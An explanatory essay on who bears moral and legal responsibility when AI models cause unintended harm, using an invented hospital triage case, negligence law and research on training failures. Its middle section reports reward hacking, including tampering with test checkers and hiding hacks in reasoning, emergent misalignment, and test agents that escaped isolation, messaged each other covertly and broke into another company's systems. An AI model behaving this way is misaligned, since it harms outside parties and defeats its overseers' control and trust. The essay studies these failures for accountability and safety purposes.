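# Who is responsible when an AI model causes harm that nobody intended

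## What it means to be responsible for a harm

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data and feedback, rather than from rules written out by a programmer. Hospitals, banks and employers use such models to sort people and to advise on decisions about them. Some of the resulting harm comes from patterns in the training data or from the training process, and nobody intended it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about who, if anyone, is responsible for such harm, partly because "responsible" can refer to several different relations between a person and a harm.

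The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed in 1968 that "responsible" has several meanings, using a story about a sea captain that Johnson quotes in full in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain's job made him responsible for everyone on board. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths. A storm can be responsible for a shipwreck only in the sense of causing it, since a storm cannot owe the victims' families compensation or an apology.

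*Causal responsibility* for a harm means having brought it about, whether or not one is to blame. In an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a careful scientist is carrying a tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) deliberately use a broad test for causation in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. A person need only be *a* cause, and a cause is any necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. By that test, most accidents have dozens of causes.

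*Blameworthiness* means deserving blame for the harm. If the scientist belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube deliberately, the events are almost the same, but now she deserves blame.

*Answerability* means owing other people an explanation of what you did and why. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, uses an example to distinguish it from blame. You come home to find your parked car badly dented, and a driver admits hitting it. You would not blame the driver straight away, but you would expect an explanation, and you could fairly object if the driver shrugged and walked off. The explanation may clear the driver, for instance if a small boy ran into the road or the steering failed despite careful maintenance. Duff holds that in ordinary moral life people owe such an explanation even for harm they caused by accident and without fault.

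*Liability* here means a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, such as an employer who has to pay for an employee's wrongdoing. Duff uses the word more widely, for being open to blame or conviction.

According to Porter and colleagues, causal responsibility is necessary for both legal liability and moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. People still infer blame from causation. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because readers take it to imply blame.

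People also slide from cause to blame in experiments. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had fifty people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated cause and blame nearly the same, giving the AI 80.4 for causing the losses and 78.4 for blame, and the user 42.2 and 45. When the story was changed so that the user ordered the hacking, a new group gave the AI 62.2 for cause but only 47.4 for blame. That group could blame a person who intended the harm. When nobody intended it, there is no such person, and intuition is probably a poor guide to whether the thing that caused the harm also deserves blame.

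### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually consider a person blameworthy only if they had enough control over the action and enough knowledge of what they were doing and what might result. Duff gives two examples in which you break a friend's Ming vase but don't deserve blame. In the first, a child rushes down the hall and pushes you into the vase, so you have no control over what happens. In the second, your friend has just put the vase behind a door that you open, so you control the door but have no way of knowing the vase is there.

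Both conditions presuppose someone capable of meeting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a young child, who can cause an outcome without yet having that capacity.

Ignorance excuses a person for causing harm only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button on the wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John did not know this would happen, but if he had failed to read a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would still blame him, because his ignorance would be his own fault.

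Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen. On the narrow view, held by Zimmerman and Vargas among others, he must have believed that an event of exactly this kind might follow. On the broad view, held by Fischer and Tognazzini among others, it is enough if he believed that someone might get hurt. The difference matters for AI models because every competent developer expects its model to make some mistakes. Nearly every developer therefore meets the knowledge condition on the broad view, but hardly any developer meets it on the narrow view when the mistake takes a form that nobody had seen before. Porter and colleagues add that the person must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care. Expecting a few errors from a useful tool is not in itself a failing, so even the broad view does not make every developer blameworthy.

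### The ladder of legal fault

The law grades fault more finely than this. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute issued in 1962, has four grades, and most American states now use them. In the text that The ALI Adviser, a site of the institute, reprints, they come to this:

- A person acts purposely when the harm is the very thing they are aiming at.
- A person acts knowingly when they are practically certain that the harm will follow, whether they want it or not.
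- A person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- A person acts negligently when they are unaware of such a risk but ought to have been aware of it.

Purpose and knowledge together are roughly what people mean by intent. The Code counts only gross lapses as negligence. Civil courts, where victims sue for compensation, set a lower bar. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Strict liability sets a still lower bar, requiring no proof of intent or negligence.

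### How a model is made, and by whom

Intent is easy to look for when one person did one thing, but many people work on an AI model before it is used with a patient or a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages of this work for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

The training stages all work in basically the same way. The model is a network of simple units. When it produces a wrong output, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (the "weights") so that the model does a little better next time. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network comes to rely on whatever patterns help. People choose the examples and the scoring but not the patterns, and they often do not know which ones the model has picked up.

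| Stage | Who acts, and what they do | What intending a harm would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Developers and data workers gather text and other material, clean it and filter it | Someone doctors the data so that a group of people fares badly |
| Pre-training | The developer, sometimes on another company's computers, has the model learn from text in bulk | Someone sets up the training to produce the harmful behaviour |
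| Supervised fine-tuning | The developer, or another company, trains the model further on examples from one field, often with labels that human workers supplied | Someone labels examples falsely in order to mislead the model |
| Reinforcement learning | The developer rewards outputs that people prefer or that prove correct, and penalises the rest | Someone rewards harmful outputs on purpose |
| Integration and deployment | Developer and deployer connect the model to other software and put it to work | Someone puts the model to work to do the harm, or is practically certain that it will |
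| Monitoring | The developer collects feedback and makes corrections | Someone learns of the harm and wants it to go on |

A harm is unintended if nobody at any stage aimed at it or was nearly certain it would happen, but people can still be at fault for it. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Nobody wanted this to happen, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing and a poor response to accident reports among the causes. Several people could have done better, though investigators found it hard to place the blame on any one of them.

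### The triage case

The following case is an invention, numbers included. It is harder than Therac-25 because nobody in it was plainly careless.

A group of hospitals uses a language model for triage. The model reads clinical notes and ranks 2 million patients a year by how urgently they need care. The hospitals' old method missed 500 emergencies a year, and the model misses 300. Forty of those 300 come from a learned shortcut, a pattern the model relies on because it worked in training, though it is not what people wanted measured. In the training data, short notes went with minor complaints. But patients who speak little of the local language also have short notes, so the model ranks some of them too low. Six of the 40 die; suppose that prompt treatment would have saved them. The developer had run every test that was standard at the time, and none revealed the shortcut. The staff used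 the model as instructed.

The company that trained the model is the developer, the hospitals are the deployer, and the staff are the users. The totals do not show whether the old method would have caught the six, because the fall from 500 to 300 is a net figure. The model may well miss some patients whom the old method would have found.

In one American health system, emergency patients who needed an interpreter tended to have shorter files, and so did patients at the least urgent triage levels. *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024) counted the words already on file at 730,968 emergency visits there. The median was 29,194 words for patients who didn't need an interpreter and 11,658 for those who did. At the two least urgent of the five triage levels, the medians were 12,288 and 9,926 words, compared with 39,727 at the second most urgent level. A model could learn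 from such files the shortcut that little text means little danger. The rule would be imperfect, because the most urgent patients also had short files (9,308 words). The notes also came from earlier visits, and the study did not set out to link patients' traits to the size of their files.

*Lost in translation* (Müller, Schröder and colleagues, 2023) examined the logs of 1,430 ambulance missions to children in northern Germany. Crews had noted nothing about earlier illnesses, current medication or what led up to the emergency for 20.0% of the foreign-language children, compared with 3.2% of the German-speaking children. The gap is wide, though the exact percentage for the foreign-language group means little because it had only 45 children.

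The invented error rates are much lower than real ones. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) estimated that staff using this standard triage scale misjudged about a third of 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments. The scale identified only 66% of critically ill patients. Error rates in triage without a model also differ by language. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a study of behavioural health visits, found that staff rated 10.4% of children from families who preferred Spanish as less urgent than they were, compared with 8.3% of children from families who preferred English.

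Every standard test could probably have missed the shortcut. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) notes that research on bias in medical AI rarely looks for bias that works through a proxy, a feature that stands in for something else, as note length does here. Checks for language now exist. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) covers tests that vary one patient trait at a time and count how often the model's urgency rating falls. In one set of results, the rating fell in 3.69% of cases when the trait was needing an interpreter and in 4.55% when it was speaking English, so the language label alone did not put patients who needed an interpreter at a disadvantage. The model in the triage case could pass an audit that changed only this label and left the length of the notes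 the same.

Anyone who has to judge the case will need to answer these questions:

1. How did training produce a ranking that nobody asked for?
2. Was someone careless after all, at the developer or in the hospitals?
3. If not, does anyone deserve blame for the six deaths, or is this a responsibility gap, where blame seems fitting but nobody meets the conditions for it?
4. Could the model itself deserve blame?
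5. How much should the six deaths count in judging people who would have made the same choices had nobody died?
6. Who should pay the families?
7. Who owes them an explanation, and of what?
8. What technical work could have exposed the shortcut, and would it change any of the other answers?

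## How training produces harm that nobody asked for

The triage model learned to rank patients partly by the length of their notes, though nobody asked it to. Researchers have studied four routes by which training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody chose. Training can reward a measurable substitute for the real goal. A model can learn to exploit flaws in how it is scored. Training on one narrow task can change behaviour on unrelated ones, and a trait can pass from one model to another through data that look harmless. These routes involve different people and leave different evidence, so anyone judging a case needs to know which route produced the harm.

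### A measured stand-in replaces the real goal

Many American health systems use algorithms to predict which patients are likely to need a lot of care, and offer those patients extra help. Industry estimates have put the reach of such tools at about 200 million people a year in the United States, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of one commercial algorithm of this kind, using the records of 49,618 primary care patients (6,079 Black and 43,539 White) at one academic hospital.

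The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Because need is hard to measure, it used spending instead, which is usually higher for sicker people. But less was spent on Black patients than on White patients who were just as ill, probably because Black patients had less access to care. If care for two equally ill patients will cost $10,000 and $7,000 next year, an algorithm that predicts both sums exactly will still rank the second patient lower.

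An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. The mistake was in the choice of what to predict, and a programmer could make it without holding any view about race. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to the audit figures cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

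Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one medical centre and warned that other installations might differ. They later developed a corrected version, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as fairer and more accurate.

### Reward hacking

The health algorithm did its assigned task of predicting costs. In reward hacking, by contrast, a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, often without doing the task at all.

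Reinforcement learning can lead to unintended harm because it reinforces whatever scores well, including cheating. In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times and an automatic checker scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. Seven are honest and fail, and one tampers with the checker and passes. The algorithm makes only the tampering more likely. Over thousands of tasks, a trick that turned up by chance can become a habit. If a task has no honest solution, only cheating can earn the reward for passing.

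Reward hacking is hard to measure in real products because a real task rarely comes with a second, trustworthy score. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle that has one. The model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which holds the test. The *proxy reward* is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it doesn't. The *true reward* is 1 only if the arithmetic is right and uses each number exactly once. Training used the proxy reward and a reward for correct formatting, but never the true reward. The researchers counted an attempt as a hack when the proxy reward was 1 and the true reward was 0.

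Two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then added an earlier stage that trained models on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model. They had kept only examples that passed the test, which is common practice, but about 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, two models that had not cheated without the examples cheated more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples, stayed near zero. These are small models on a toy puzzle, but cheats could enter real training data the same way, because filtering by results removes honest failures and leaves in any cheating that passes.

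A model that cheats on arithmetic puzzles is mostly a nuisance, but it would be more worrying if learning to cheat changed how the model behaved elsewhere. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that this can happen. A model learned about ways to fool an automatic code checker, either from its instructions or from extra training documents, and then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the tricks worked. It began to use them, and it also showed misaligned reasoning, meaning reasoning at odds with what its developers wanted, sometimes behind a final answer that looked safe. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts the study as evidence that reward hacking in a company's production training can lead to broad misbehaviour.

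The cheating is easy to reproduce. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, copied the set-up with four openly available models and 1,461 programming tasks. One of the tricks was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison comes out right. All four models learned to hack, even when their instructions did not mention hacking. Instructions that described and forbade the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but did not stop it. In the runs without any mention of hacking, the models' written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks by two of the models and nearly all of the hacks by the other two.

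It is less certain how far the damage spreads. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found that reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight, but they saw no broad misalignment. Both companies found effects beyond the cheating, but their findings differ on how far those effects go, which may be due to differences in training.

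### Narrow training spreads

Narrow habits other than cheating can also spread. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code can make its behaviour malicious more generally. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and then asked it about unrelated topics. Its answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated ones.

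Other teams have reproduced the effect many times. Wang and colleagues produced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, again using 6,000 examples each. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data. They also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, where the model saw no bad answers written by anyone else but received higher scores for giving bad answers of its own.

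In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions between 17% and 35% of the time. After fine-tuning on good answers about the same subjects, they did so at most 0.42% of the time. So the misalignment was caused by the harmful content of the training answers rather than by fine-tuning itself.

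Fine-tuning a model on flawed code can lead it to suggest robbing banks. The best-known explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its pre-training text, and the bad examples bring out an unpleasant one. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns. They compared the patterns before and after fine-tuning, and one that grew stronger corresponded to what they called a "toxic persona". Turning it up in the original model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

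To find the source of such characters, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that set off the same kinds of pattern, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that an AI model had written from the same material did. Wang and colleagues also had trouble producing the effect with text written by people. Developers therefore seem more likely to cause emergent misalignment by accident when they train on AI-written answers than when they train on human text.

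Some researchers doubt that the effect is as solid as it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. Much of that depended on the length of the answers in the data. With lengths evened out, the models could swing back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Measurement is also weak, because most studies use a few dozen questions at most and let another model grade the answers. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items on eight models and thirteen datasets. They still found the effect, with almost none in the comparison models trained on good answers. But two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause an open question, because each explanation rests on different models and data and nobody has tested the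 explanations against one another.

### Traits pass through innocent-looking data

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a careful reader could at least have found the bad examples. Cloud and colleagues described a case in 2025 where there is nothing to find. They called it *subliminal learning*, and the basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats.
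2. The teacher writes something unrelated, such as lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes everything except the numbers.
3. A "student" model that started out identical to the teacher trains on those lists.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal. It now says "cat" more often than before.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers per animal. In one set-up, a student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, and in 50.4% afterward.

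The lists carry a signal that no human reader would notice. At a few positions, a teacher that loves wolves would pick a different digit from a teacher that loves something else. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which hiding those positions from the student during training mostly removed the effect. The signal normally works only when the teacher and student are built on the same base model, because matching the teacher's distinctive digits then pushes the student's weights toward the teacher's. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that a trait can cross between different models if the training questions cover a wide enough range of subjects.

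A teacher model may pass on a preference without writing any of the text the student trains on. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs, each scored by a judge model with a hidden preference, and still picked up that preference. This stopped when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges with different preferences.

The trait can be harmful, unlike a love of wolves. Domingues and colleagues list Cloud's experiments among the ways researchers have produced emergent misalignment.

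It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared when they trained a small set of added weights (a method known as LoRA) but vanished when they trained the whole model. It also faded if the student's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training, and with an empty instruction, the wolf-loving model in their experiment fell back to 12.9%. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. They used a fine-tuning service whose inner workings OpenAI does not publish, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation holds there.

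### The Hugging Face incident

The most complete real case so far came in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

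The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent has to break into a program and bring back a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. It had left out some of the safeguards used in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability.

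On 8 July, some agents that had got stuck on the test began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. They also found a way onto the internet and looked for help there. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, though an internal team had seen earlier signs in May. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

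OpenAI found four patterns of behaviour behind the incident, the first of which was reward hacking. The agents tried to get the answers without doing the work, which training had sometimes rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that agents had probed their surroundings in this way more and more often during one of the main model's training runs.

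The cheating did not help the agents in the test. Most of them had already worked out the right flag from public code. But they had read that the test checked how an agent found its flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in the hope of making their answers look legitimate, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

The agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task may still be solvable, but training had included tasks that really were blocked. In May, for example, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet from files that were only online. On a task like that, an agent gets no reward for stopping but might get some by finding a way around the rules.

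The third pattern was unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official tool, and it believes they kept trying to communicate when they had no such tool. If so, a useful behaviour spread to situations where nobody wanted it, which is similar to emergent misalignment but milder. During the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

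Finally, agents took on goals from one another. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Agents can pick up goals this way without further training. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models ten programs written by a cheating model as reference material. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9% of its own programs, while GPT-5.5 cheated in 0.4%.

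The events are well documented, but their causes in training are less certain. The evidence for those causes comes from OpenAI's own review of its records, and checking OpenAI's report was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. OpenAI says only that rewarding this kind of probing "may have contributed" to what the model did later. A rising rate during training fits that explanation but does not prove it.

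Anthropic had a similar problem and has found it harder to explain. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration the models could reach the internet. Anthropic first described this as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

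Anthropic later changed its mind. In a follow-up assessment, which added a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating real systems as simulated. Even with full access to its own records, Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the bias when it searched its training data. The bias appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks were probably not rewarding it directly.

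### Telling the routes apart

For each route, there is a check that can give evidence that it led to the harm. All of these checks require access to the model or its training data, so outsiders will usually need the developer's help.

| Route | Check | Result that points to this route |
|---|---|---|
| Measured stand-in | Compare what the model learned to predict with what people wanted to know, one group of people at a time | The predictions are accurate, but people with equal needs get different scores |
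| Reward hacking | Score the same outputs again with a checker that the model cannot influence | Outputs pass the original check and fail the new one |
| Narrow training that spreads | Ask about subjects outside the fine-tuning data, and do the same with a model fine-tuned on good answers to the same questions | Only the first model misbehaves |
| Hidden trait from another model | Find out whether another model wrote or scored the training data, then retrain with a version of that model that lacks the trait | The behaviour disappears |

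A case can match more than one row, as the Hugging Face incident probably does.

In the triage case, three of the routes are easy to rule out. The model did not get around its scoring, since ranking patients by note length is a crude way of doing the job but works for most of them. The harm occurred in the task the model was trained for, so it did not spread from another task. And there is no need to explain the harm by a hidden trait, because anyone can check the length of a note.

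That leaves the measured stand-in, which only partly matches the triage case. In the health algorithm, the stand-in was the target, since the model predicted cost when people wanted to know about illness. In the triage case, the stand-in is an input, note length, which takes the place of danger. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls the first problem *label bias* and the second *modeling bias*. Its example of modeling bias is a model that predicted strokes partly from whether a patient had been screened for colon cancer. Screening has no bearing on strokes, but it shows that a patient uses a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who don't. Note length causes much the same problem in the triage model.

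A simple way to confirm this is to add sentences with no medical content to the notes of patients who turned out to be emergencies and see whether those patients move up the ranking. If they do, the model is relying on length.

The training target also needs to be checked. If the model learned from urgency ratings that staff gave earlier patients, and staff underrated people who spoke little of the local language, the ratings would contain the same error. Longer notes would then close only part of the gap. Nothing in the facts of the case suggests this happened, so the conclusion is that the model learned a shortcut.

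The shortcut got through the standard tests because it also works on the test cases, which usually come from the same records as the training data. And 40 missed emergencies among 2 million patients lower the model's overall accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points.

A reviewer could have seen the word "cost" in the health algorithm's design and asked about it before training began. A reviewer would have found nothing about note length in the triage model's design, and nobody would have discovered the shortcut without thinking to test for it.

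## Checking whether someone was careless after all

Nobody thought to test whether the triage model relied on note length, but perhaps somebody should have. Harm that looks like an accident often turns out to involve carelessness, as it did with the Therac-25 radiation machine, and then someone can be blamed in the ordinary way. Anyone judging a case should therefore look for negligence before considering harder questions about gaps in responsibility.

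### What a victim has to prove

People in California are responsible for injuries they cause on purpose or through "want of ordinary care or skill", according to *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Many other places have similar rules. A victim who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury.

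A *duty* of care is an obligation not to harm certain people through carelessness. The hospitals clearly owe their patients this duty. The developer of the triage model has never met the patients, but it knows that hospitals will use the model's output to rank them, so a court would probably find that it owes them a duty too.

A *breach* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. The standard is objective, so a developer can be in breach even if it did its best.

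The triage developer can point out that it ran every standard test, which helps its case but does not settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after their crews, who had no working radios, missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the American judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. In medicine, courts give more weight to common practice, which helps the hospital staff more than it helps the developer.

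*Causation* here means that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had taken the precaution they skipped. For the triage developer, this means comparing the model as it was with the same model after the missing test. The families have to show that the test would have revealed the shortcut and that the developer would then have fixed it, but not that the hospitals' old method would have caught the six patients.

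### Foreseeing errors but not this error

*Foreseeability* causes the most trouble in AI cases because developers expect mistakes but often don't know which ones. British courts faced a similar problem in two 1960s cases about burns and decided them differently.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody could have expected, and he was severely burned. The House of Lords found in his favour because anyone could have expected a child to get burned by a paraffin lamp, and the surprising way it happened did not matter.

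In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker let an asbestos-cement lid slip into a vat of very hot molten liquid. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal found for the employer because the eruption, unlike a splash, was not foreseeable. Nobody knew at the time that the lid would react to such heat.

The result in such cases depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. In the triage case, any developer could have foreseen that an urgent patient might wait too long, but perhaps none could have foreseen that this would happen because the patient's notes were short.

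The broad description seems right for the triage case, since triage exists to prevent overlooked emergencies. But the families also have to prove a breach, and releasing a useful model that makes some mistakes is not in itself a breach. A developer cannot test for mistakes in general, because each test is designed to find a particular fault and costs money. The families therefore have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, which is hard when nobody had thought of the fault.

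### Hand's formula

Fifteen years after the tug case, Hand proposed a way of deciding which precautions a reasonable person would take. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand had to decide whether it was careless to leave the barge unattended. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) and the loss if the accident happened (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

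B < P × L

Suppose the triage developer can list 200 shortcuts that its model might have learned, and checking for each one costs $100,000, or $20 million in total. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that one of these shortcuts will cause a loss of $60 million, which is $10 million for each of the six deaths. The expected loss is 5% of $60 million, or $3 million. The checks would cost almost seven times that much, so skipping them is not careless.

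The answer changes once someone discovers that the model relies on note length, because a single check costing $100,000 then guards against a nearly certain loss.

| Precaution | Burden (B) | Probability (P) | Expected loss (P × L) | Careless to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for all 200 shortcuts | $20 million | 5% | $3 million | No |
| Check for one of the 200, if all are equally likely | $100,000 | 0.025% | $15,000 | No |
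| Check for note length once the shortcut is known | $100,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly $60 million | Yes |

A developer can run some of the checks and skip the rest. At these prices, a check is worth running if the shortcut has more than a 1 in 600 chance of causing the loss. If all 200 shortcuts are equally likely, each has a 1 in 4,000 chance, which is too low to justify a check. But if the developer had reason to think note length had a 1% chance of causing the loss, the expected loss from that shortcut would be $600,000, six times the cost of the check. A good lawyer for the families would therefore ignore the other 199 shortcuts and look for evidence that the developer should have suspected note length.

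Based on the figures given, the triage developer was not careless, provided that there was no specific reason to suspect note length beforehand. The staff were not careless either, since they followed their instructions and had no sign that anything was wrong.

Whether the hospitals were careless is less clear. They could have compared missed emergencies across groups of patients, which probably takes much less work than 200 checks and doesn't require anyone to guess the shortcut. But this comparison is only possible after emergencies have been missed, and with 40 cases a year spread over a group of hospitals, the pattern might well not have shown up before the six patients died. The hospitals would become careless if they let the model run for years without making the comparison.

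### Where the formula runs out

The result depends on the period the figures cover, and the $60 million is one year's loss. If the model ran for seven years and nobody noticed the shortcut, the loss would be $420 million, and a 5% chance of that is $21 million. That is more than the checks cost, so skipping them would be careless. The developer can reasonably skip them only if someone will be watching the results after release.

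The burden can include more than money. The model misses 200 fewer emergencies a year than the old method. If the checks delayed its release by six months, the hospitals would miss about 100 emergencies that the model would have caught. If those were as deadly as the 40 missed because of the shortcut, about 15 people would die because of the delay.

Nobody knows the probability of an accident (P) or the size of the loss (L) beforehand, and afterwards people tend to overestimate how likely the accident was. Hand wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the burden was the only one of the three quantities that anyone could ever measure, and often even that was impossible. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have done, rather than asking juries to multiply anything. The formula is mainly a way of organising the argument.

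A shortcut that nobody has imagined is a bigger problem. The calculation works only if note length was on the list of 200. Otherwise, the developer could have spent the whole $20 million and still missed it.

The formula is also open to a moral objection, because it adds up costs and losses without regard to who bears them. In the triage case, the developer saves the cost of the checks and most patients benefit from the model, while people who speak little of the local language bear the extra risk. Someone who thinks patients have a right to equal care will not accept a large saving for one group as a reason to leave another in danger.

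### How research turns accidents into negligence

The employer in *Doughty* had an excuse because the eruption was unforeseeable. Once people knew why the liquid had erupted, an employer who used the same kind of lid could no longer use that excuse. Research on AI makes harms foreseeable in the same way. Before Obermeyer and colleagues published their audit in 2019, a developer might have been excused for using health spending as a stand-in for medical need. A developer who does it now without checking for racial disparities has a much weaker excuse.

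Developers are expected to keep up with such findings. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about asbestos insulation, an American appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which included following the research. It is less clear how much a developer has to work out from what it reads. Patterson and colleagues reported in 2024 that emergency patients who needed an interpreter tended to have much shorter files, but they were not studying triage models. A developer who read the paper would have had to connect the finding to its own training data. That is probably too much to expect of an ordinary developer in 2024, but the developer would have little excuse once someone had published a case like the triage one.

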